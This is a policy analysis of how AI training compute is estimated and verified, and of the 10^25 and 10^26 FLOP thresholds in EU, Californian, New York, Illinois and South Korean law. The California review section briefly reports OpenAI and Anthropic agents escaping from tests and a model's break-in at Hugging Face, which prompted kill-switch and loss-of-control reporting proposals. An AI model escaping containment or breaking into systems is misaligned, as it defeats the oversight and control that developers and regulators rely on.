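Developers estimate training compute from their chip use or from the model's design and data. Outside researchers use the same methods with much less information, and their estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more, so nobody can publish a reliable list of the models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP without the developers' help.

### The two methods in the EU guidelines

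The European Commission lets a provider use any estimation method that is accurate enough, and its guidelines describe two. The hardware-based method uses this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips sit idle part of the time while data arrives from memory or earlier calculations finish.

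Suppose a developer trains a model on 30,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to that of an Nvidia H100 using 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the total is:

30,000 × (8.64 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

A developer knows how many chips it has, how fast they are and how long it plans to run them. Utilisation is harder to predict. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, which gives a wide range of totals for the same run:

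| Utilisation | Training compute | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| 30% | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| 50% | 1.30 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| 60% | 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes |

The model exceeds California's threshold if utilisation is above about 39%, and it far exceeds the EU's threshold in every row. Once training starts, the developer can measure utilisation directly, so the uncertainty matters most before training and for outsiders.

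If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. Using 20,000 chips for 50 days and then 40,000 for another 50 gives the same total as the example. The peak speed must also match the number format used in training. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained in 8 bits but used the 16-bit speed in the formula would report about half the true total.

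The architecture-based method multiplies the number of operations in one forward and backward pass by the number of passes during training. For most language models, this reduces to the 6ND formula. Repeated tokens count each time they are used, so in one of the Commission's examples, a model trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens is counted as having trained on about 10 trillion.

The Commission recommends the 6ND shortcut only for "large" models, but its test for "large" seems to contain a mistake. It compares one-twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters, whereas the 2020 scaling paper it cites compares it with the model's width. Read literally, the test would count a model with a million parameters, tiny by current standards, as large even at a context length of 128,000 tokens. The mistake has little practical effect as long as most training uses short texts.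 Only about 5% of Llama 3.1 405B's training used very long texts. For that model, a detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which includes the attention computation that 6ND omits, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more than 6ND.

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't reveal the model's design. But it measures everything the chips did, so if a developer runs evaluations, which the EU excludes, on the same chips at the same time as training, the developer can't separate the two using the utilisation logs. The method also misses work done on other companies' hardware, such as generating synthetic data with a rival's model over the internet. A developer with a complicated training process may therefore have to use the hardware method for some stages and count operations for others.

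### The margin of error

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin allows for estimates made before training is complete, when utilisation and running time are still forecasts.

A provider that plans for 40% utilisation stays within the margin if actual utilisation is between 28% and 52%. A report of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would be acceptable if the true total was between about 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.9 × 10^25. The notice requires two significant figures, so the reported figure looks more precise than the estimate has to be.

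If an acceptable estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be above or below the 10^25 threshold. A provider in this range takes less risk by notifying, since it can contest the presumption in the same notice but may be fined if it doesn't notify.

The assumed utilisation determines whether one of the Commission's examples exceeds the lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, its criterion for a general-purpose model. The example is an image model that took 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40%, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22.

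The three state laws specify what to include in the total but give no estimation method or margin of error. A California developer whose best estimate is 9.5 × 10^25 operations has to decide how much uncertainty it can accept.

### How outsiders estimate undisclosed models

Most leading developers don't publish enough information for anyone else to repeat their calculation of training compute. The main independent source is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Its documentation, *Estimation*, describes how it estimates compute when information is missing.

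Epoch prefers to count operations when it knows a model's design and the amount of training data, because it usually has to guess utilisation when it uses the hardware method. Erben and colleagues advise the opposite, but the two positions are compatible because a developer has utilisation logs and wants to keep its design secret, while an outsider has no logs but may know the design from a published paper.

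When Epoch lacks those details, it looks for information about hardware. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI disclosed that training took about 2,500 days of computing on V100 chips. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, and calculated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For Mistral Large, a language model from the French company Mistral, Epoch estimated the compute from the known training cost and the rental price of chips.

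If neither method is possible, Epoch infers compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's score. It takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate. When Epoch tested this on several models whose totals were known, using only their scores, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third below the known total, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24, more than four times the known total.

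This technique works worst for the newest models. Better training methods produce higher scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the training compute of newer ones. Epoch also doesn't use it for reasoning models such as o1, which improve their scores by doing more computation for each answer. Epoch lists o1 as probably above 10^25 FLOP, partly because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, but doesn't give a number.

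Epoch gives each database entry a confidence label with a 90% range:

- "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of 3.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10.
- "Speculative" means within a factor of 31.

The documentation cites GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry, since its estimate rests on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Epoch's figure is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A factor of 31 in each direction gives a range from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, which includes both main legal thresholds. That range is probably too wide for GPT-4, but it shows why a single figure from the database can't prove that a law applies.

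Epoch's total also differs from the legal totals because Epoch records fine-tuning in a separate column, whereas the EU and the American states include it. A model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning could therefore exceed a legal threshold even if Epoch's main figure is below it.

### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI's published table lists 33 models estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. Epoch rates nine of those estimates as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch can't rule out that they exceed it. The table's newest models date from mid-2025, so it omits well over a year of releases, even though the underlying database was updated on 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

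Only two models in the table have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and Epoch AI's notes give a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could be below 10^26. A more recent Epoch summary, from September 2026, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. By Epoch's estimates, that brings the number of models above 10^26 to three.

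In spring 2026, secondary reports put the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at either 12 or "more than 30", and both figures were about a year old by then. The smaller figure is probably a count of developers, because the 33 models in Epoch's table come from 12 companies. The larger figure is a count of models. Longterm Wiki, for example, repeats Epoch's June 2025 total of over 30.

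None of these counts gives the number of models covered by a law. Epoch counts all versions built on one base model as a single entry. It also includes three video generators that may not count as general-purpose, and models that may never reach the EU market, such as some Chinese ones. One entry, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch listed it.

### What forecasters expected

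*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, an April 2025 paper by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning first projected the world's total AI computing, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. For 2025 and 2026, they assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models and the rest to answering users, experiments and other work. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

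Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, based its forecasts on the largest expected training run and the number of notable models released each year. Its central forecast for the 10^26 threshold was similar.

| Forecast or count | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI table, models to mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
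| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Epoch AI forecast, start of 2027 | Not given here | About 30 (10 to 80) |

The ranges from Kumar and Manning are 90% intervals, and Epoch's are its conservative and aggressive scenarios. All the figures are running totals.

Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 was on track when Epoch last published a full table, in mid-2025. Their median was 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, and Epoch's table listed 33, about halfway between. Comparing that count with their forecast of 77 for the end of 2026 would be misleading, because the table doesn't include models released since mid-2025.

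The forecasts for 10^26 now look too high. Epoch's pages identify three models, against Kumar and Manning's lower bound of 12. Some of the difference must be due to secrecy, since a company can pass 10^26 without disclosing it. But developers have also changed how they use compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large AI companies use a lot of it on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to an expensive run. Under most of the legal definitions, those experiments don't count towards the final model's total, so a company can use much more compute overall while its models stay below the threshold.

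The past accuracy of Kumar and Manning's method is weak evidence of its accuracy for 2026. They found that their 90% ranges contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so this was not a test on new data. Small differences in assumptions can also change such forecasts greatly. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models.

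### Anthropic's disclosure and the 10^26 laws

Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The company knows its own totals, but it didn't name the models or explain how it counted compute, except to say that it included training after pre-training. If it left out the compute used to generate synthetic data, for example, some of those models could exceed 10^26 FLOP on a broader reading of California's law.

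If the statement also holds under the legal definition, most of the 2026 Claude models are not frontier models in California, and they won't be in New York or Illinois when those laws take effect. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when releasing such a model, or report a critical safety incident that involves only that model. In South Korea, the same models would be outside the Article 32 safety duties, whatever their capabilities.

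Anthropic could still be covered, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. The statement is consistent with Anthropic having such a model in 2026, and Claude Opus 4, from 2025, may also exceed the threshold. The state laws would then apply to Anthropic's largest models but not to smaller ones that may be nearly as capable and have many more users.

The EU would be much less affected. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be below the American and Korean thresholds but at five times the EU's. The statement says that many of the models were far below 10^26 but not whether any were below 10^25, so it doesn't show that any of them falls outside the EU presumption.

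### The EU's list of models

An official list of systemic-risk models could settle some of these questions. Article 52 of the Act requires the European Commission to publish one, but it does not appear to have done so as of December 2026, sixteen months after this part of the Act began to apply.

A complete list would show which models carry the extra duties, which Epoch's estimates can't show. It still couldn't be used to count the models above 10^25 FLOP, because it would omit any whose provider had successfully contested the presumption and include any smaller models that the Commission had designated.

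### Checking what developers report

All the developer laws rely on the developer's own calculation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined the EU Act, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary testing in April 2026, and found that none had an independent technical way to verify reported compute. Verification is even weaker in the American states, where a developer that calculates 9 × 10^25 operations for its only large model has nothing to file, so officials may never learn that there was a figure to check.

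A regulator could start by asking for both kinds of estimate and comparing them. Erben and colleagues recommend that a provider's notice include the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and number format, the planned running time, and the assumptions behind the calculation. For the architecture-based estimate, a regulator would also need the number of active parameters and training tokens, which companies tend to guard more closely. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP from the 6ND formula, but the estimate based on its hardware logs is 1.04 × 10^26. The two estimates differ by about 15%, well within the EU's margin, but they fall on opposite sides of 10^26. The regulator would have to look at each stage of training to find out why they differ.

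Logs for each chip would be hard to handle because some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for the whole cluster. Failures have little effect on the compute total. During Llama 3's training, they occurred about every three hours and reduced utilisation by an estimated 1%.

Cloud companies could provide a check that doesn't depend on the developer. They already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. The run in the first example would appear as 72 million chip-hours, or 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. If the developer claimed only 2 × 10^25, its chips would have been running at less than 8% of peak speed, far below the usual range. A claim of 9 × 10^25 would imply a plausible 35%. A regulator can therefore use billing records to detect a large understatement, but not to determine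 whether a borderline model is above or below 10^26.

Confirming that a developer has disclosed every training run is harder. A company can divide its work among several cloud providers, none of which sees the total, or use its own data centres. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software has identified AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large computing site, but a site running climate simulations may look much the same as one training AI.

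Meters built into the chips would give a more direct count. H100s already have performance counters, but these are designed for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's software could interfere with them. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure meters and another four years to deploy them widely enough. By that estimate, a programme that began now would take until at least 2032.

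Even a perfect meter would count operations without showing what they were for. EU rules count the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not the compute used for evaluations, so a regulator would still need the developer's records to separate the two. If those records are incomplete, someone inside the company may be the only one who knows, which is why Erben and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the ways to verify training compute.

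## How thresholds are revised, and the dispute over where to set them

The European Commission and the South Korean government can change their thresholds without passing a new law. In California, New York and Illinois the number is in the statute, so changing it normally takes a vote in the legislature. Critics of the EU's 10^25 threshold want a higher one, while Anthropic has proposed a US federal threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the figure in the state laws.

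### Who can change each figure

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can then block the measure by objecting within three months, but they cannot rewrite it. Either can extend the period by another three months.

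Article 51 names two developments that could justify changing the threshold: better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, as they are under the FRONTIER Act. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because large training runs become cheaper and a greater number of unremarkable models pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also add benchmarks to Article 51 and update the Annex XIII criteria for designating smaller models. It could therefore raise the threshold while making it easier to designate efficient models below it.

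South Korea sets its 10^26 FLOP threshold in the Enforcement Decree, which the president and cabinet can amend without a vote in the National Assembly. They could raise or lower it, or drop the two extra criteria. They could not replace compute with another measure, such as revenue, because Article 32 of the Act makes the safety duties depend on cumulative training compute.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the California Assembly analysis, amendments removed that power and instead required the Department of Technology to send recommendations to the legislature. Under the final text, the department can only recommend changes to the definition, although the legal publication Lawfare describes it as able to update the definition itself.

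The California Department of Technology must consider whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It should aim for definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training starts, and that someone other than the developer can verify. The department accepted public comments until June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows a new deadline every January with no end date.

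The department must also align its recommendation with any definition adopted in a federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of the state law. A federal threshold of 10^25 could therefore lead the department to recommend the same number for California, provided Congress had not preempted the state law. The legislature would not have to follow the recommendation.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly review mainly as protection against scope creep, since cheaper computing could bring more developers over a fixed threshold. A year later, missing capable models that stay below the threshold looks at least as urgent a problem as catching ordinary ones that pass it. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that the department has to consider both.

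New York and Illinois can change their thresholds by amending the law, as New York did in March 2026 when it rewrote its definition of a frontier model. The US outbound investment rule may be the first of the six regimes to change, because the Treasury has to issue new regulations by mid-March 2027 anyway.

### California's November 2026 review

California began a second review, separate from the Department of Technology's, after OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped from tests. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law within two months. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked for ways to require outside safety evaluators and a "kill switch", and to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

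California's Government Operations Agency published its report on 18 November, with advice from four outside experts. Its main proposals appear in the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards, which companies now write for themselves, and independent evaluators would test models during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The agency argues that unless the state has the authority to act, developments like the recent escapes could become more frequent and people could lose track of how AI systems are developing.

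An event like the July break-in at Hugging Face can fall outside SB 53 either because nobody was hurt or because the model was trained with too little compute. Under the incident-reporting proposal, the agency would require companies to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. But if the definition of a frontier model stayed the same, a company would still have no duty to report an escape by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The headline proposals in the governor's announcement do not include a new compute threshold.

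It isn't settled which companies the new standards would bind. The governor's office writes that "all AI companies" would have to follow them, while Wiblin describes them as minimum standards for every large frontier company. If legislators adopt the broader version, who has to meet the standards will no longer depend on training compute, but if they keep California's current definition of a large frontier developer, the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue will still apply.

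The agency also wants to measure compute differently. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a duty to disclose how much computing a company uses to automate AI development. In Wiblin's account, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. This would cover experimental work that a model's training total leaves out. Officials would know, for example, if a laboratory kept every finished model below 10^26 operations but used ten times that amount on automated experiments.

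A cap on the share of its computing that a company may use for automated research would allow companies with more computing to do more of this research. Under a 10% cap, a company with 10^28 operations available could use 10^27 for automated research, while a company with 10^26 could use only 10^25. If the danger comes from the absolute amount of automated research, the state would also need to limit the number of operations.

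*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, also lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early design decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws, in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government checks their claims. If that is the law's purpose, the threshold should cover the companies with the most useful evidence. A developer with a leading model trained using 5 × 10^25 operations probably knows more about current risks than one with a two-year-old model trained using 1.5 × 10^26, but SB 53 covers only the developer of the older model.

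None of the November proposals is law. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to follow through. Wiblin explains that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect the day the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Bills passed in a special session need only simple majorities and take effect about three months after the session ends. Unless legislators use one of these faster routes, California's threshold will remain 10^26 throughout 2027.

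### The case for a higher threshold in Europe

France, Germany and experts who drafted the EU's code of practice have asked for a threshold above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, but it does not appear to have adopted a delegated act by December.

The Act's definition of systemic risk supports raising the threshold. A model has systemic risk if it matches the most advanced models, and those are now trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice the threshold and that Grok 4 used about fifty times the threshold. A model trained today with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, using ordinary methods, is unlikely to match the most advanced ones. Its developer still has to apply for an exemption, which the AI Office has to review, and meet the extra duties in the meantime.

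Supporters of the current threshold reply that such models can already use the exemption procedure, and that a higher threshold would miss some of the models that matter. If the EU moved to 10^26, a leading model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer carry the presumption. The Commission could still designate it, but would first have to notice the model and collect evidence, probably after its release. With the threshold at 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of it becoming known that it will. Raising the threshold would therefore shift the work of starting an assessment from the company to a small public office that may not know what the company is building.

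A smaller increase might meet both concerns. With a threshold of 3 × 10^25, the company with the 1.5 × 10^25 model would have nothing to file, and the leading model at 5 × 10^25 would still be covered. The public cannot tell how well this compromise would work, because companies have not published where the most capable recent models fall between 10^25 and 10^26. The notices that providers have sent to the Commission should contain much of this information, so the Commission is better placed than its critics to choose a number.

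### Anthropic's 10^25 and the start-up objection

In the United States, the argument is about whether 10^26 is too high. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes a draft bill, attributed to Anthropic, that was circulating in Congress in October and would classify models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has served as the White House's AI adviser, replied that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He argued that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

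Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is the best evidence for the lower threshold of 10^25. Improvements in algorithms also support it. If algorithms keep improving at the rate cited earlier, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two and a half years of progress. After that, a fixed threshold of 10^25 would have the same weakness that 10^26 has today.

Sacks is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the cost of 10^25 FLOP would fall from about $7 million to about $1 million in roughly six years. A well-funded start-up can already afford the higher figure. But only 12 companies had produced the models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's table by mid-2025. When Sacks says "most of Silicon Valley," he is making a prediction about the next decade and assuming that Congress would never update the threshold.

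Many start-ups build products by fine-tuning a model that someone else trained, and they could come within the law much sooner if it adds the original developer's compute to theirs. A start-up that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B would begin at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, already over a threshold of 10^25. Lawfare raises this problem with California's law and gives the example of Airbnb, which has enough revenue to count as large and makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of Chinese models. Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a Qwen model for customer service. At a threshold of 10^26, this would happen only with a very large Qwen model, but lowering the threshold to 10^25 would include more of them.

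Lawfare points out that ignoring the original developer's compute also has a drawback, because application companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could then fine-tune downloadable models and offer capabilities near the frontier with little oversight. It suggests counting all the compute towards the model while limiting which companies qualify as frontier developers. Similarly, under the EU's one-third rule, a company that makes a small change to a large model does not become its provider.

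A condition on developer size would resolve most of Sacks's objection. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. If the bill defined "large" as California does, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would avoid the duties reserved for large developers no matter how much compute it used. The objection would then apply only to any duties the bill placed on every developer above 10^25.

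Publications from two think tanks reflect widespread dissatisfaction with the current definitions. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure and incident reports over technical mandates, but lists the definition of a frontier model among its concerns. In Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado warns that a broad definition would impose unnecessary rules on relatively benign models, but also considers a narrow one dangerous. Both think tanks would have reason to prefer a threshold that officials could raise or lower over the one in the FRONTIER Act, which officials could only raise.

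### Alternatives to training compute

California's expert working group considered this question before the legislature passed SB 53. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, favoured weighing the results of risk evaluations and a model's effects after release alongside its size. Laws and bills already contain several such measures, and four invented developers show how differently they work:

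- An established laboratory has $8 billion in annual revenue and has spent $12 billion on AI in three years. Its leading model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP.
- A new laboratory has $20 million in revenue and has spent $2 billion. Its leading model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- A retailer has $30 billion in revenue and has spent $100 million. Its unremarkable model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
- A start-up has $5 million in revenue and has spent $15 million. It distilled a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that performs near the frontier when it computes for a long time on each answer.

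| Test | Established laboratory | New laboratory | Retailer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | No | No |
| More than 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | No | No | No | No |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| More than 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| More than 10^25 FLOP and at least $1 billion spent on AI in three years | Yes | Yes | No | No |
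| Capability test alone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| More than 10^25 FLOP, or capability test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Revenue is easy to verify and companies know it in advance, but it only measures a company's sales. California applies its heaviest duties to companies that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. This combination, shown in the second row, covers none of the four companies, although three of them have models near the frontier. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 while keeping the revenue test would cover the retailer but not the new laboratory.

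Spending, which the FRONTIER Act uses to sort developers into categories, separates the laboratories from the retailer better. It also includes money spent on experiments and reinforcement learning, whichever model benefits. But a diversified company can partly decide what it books as AI development, so the figure would be harder for outsiders to check than revenue. A spending threshold would also not cover the start-up, because it achieved its results cheaply.

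Only a capability test would identify the start-up's model, and only if testers let the model compute for as long as its users can. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task in one attempt. If it can make 20 independent attempts and recognise a success, its chance rises to about 88%. A law based on test results would have to specify how much computation the model can use during the test, or a developer could pass by allowing very little. Better tools can also make a model more capable after the test, so testers would need to repeat it.

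The Department of Technology prefers definitions that companies can apply before training, and capability tests do worst on this criterion. A law that relied on tests alone could not require precautions during the first training run. A test of one kind of danger could also miss others. The federal government's cyber benchmark, for example, would miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at biology.

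The number of users measures a model's reach. Annex XIII of the EU Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission weighs this when it considers a designation. A user count would identify a modest model that many firms depend on, which a compute threshold can miss. It would not help with a model that a company has not released, and the July break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing.

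Whether combining measures helps depends on how the law joins them. Joining conditions with "and", as SB 1047 did and South Korea's rule does, narrows the law with each added condition, so it can exempt the retailer but never cover the start-up. Joining them with "or" has the opposite effect. The EU comes closest to this, with a presumption at 10^25 FLOP and a power for the Commission to designate models below it. The presumption can prompt a notice before training, and designation can cover an efficient model afterwards, so each makes up for the other's main weakness if the Commission uses its power. A legislature that wanted to protect small companies could add a spending condition to the compute test alone and apply the capability test to every company.

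### What a change would do to the tenfold difference

The thresholds in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea are ten times the EU's. The proposals now under discussion would change that ratio in different ways:

| Change | Effect on the ratio to the EU threshold |
|---|---|
| EU raises its threshold to 5 × 10^25 | Falls from ten to two everywhere |
| EU raises its threshold to 10^26 | Difference disappears |
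| California alone lowers its threshold to 10^25 | Disappears for California, stays at ten for New York, Illinois and South Korea |
| Congress adopts 10^25 and overrides the state laws | Disappears for the United States, stays at ten for South Korea |
| Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, and officials later raise its threshold to 10^27 | Rises to a hundred for the federal law |
| EU raises its threshold to 10^26 and Congress adopts 10^25 | Reverses, with the American federal threshold a tenth of the EU's |

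The effect of closing the tenfold gap between the thresholds depends on which one moves. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is now above the EU threshold and below the others. If the EU moved to 10^26, none of the developer laws would cover that model on the basis of its training compute. If Congress and South Korea moved to 10^25, the model would be above the threshold everywhere, although South Korea would still apply its other criteria. Either change would help a company that wants uniform rules, but only the second would help a regulator worried about efficient models.

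Setting the thresholds at the same number would not make them identical either, because the laws count training compute differently. If the European threshold were 10^26 FLOP, Model M would still exceed it, at 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP including the compute used to generate its private synthetic data. Its status in California would depend on whether that compute counts.
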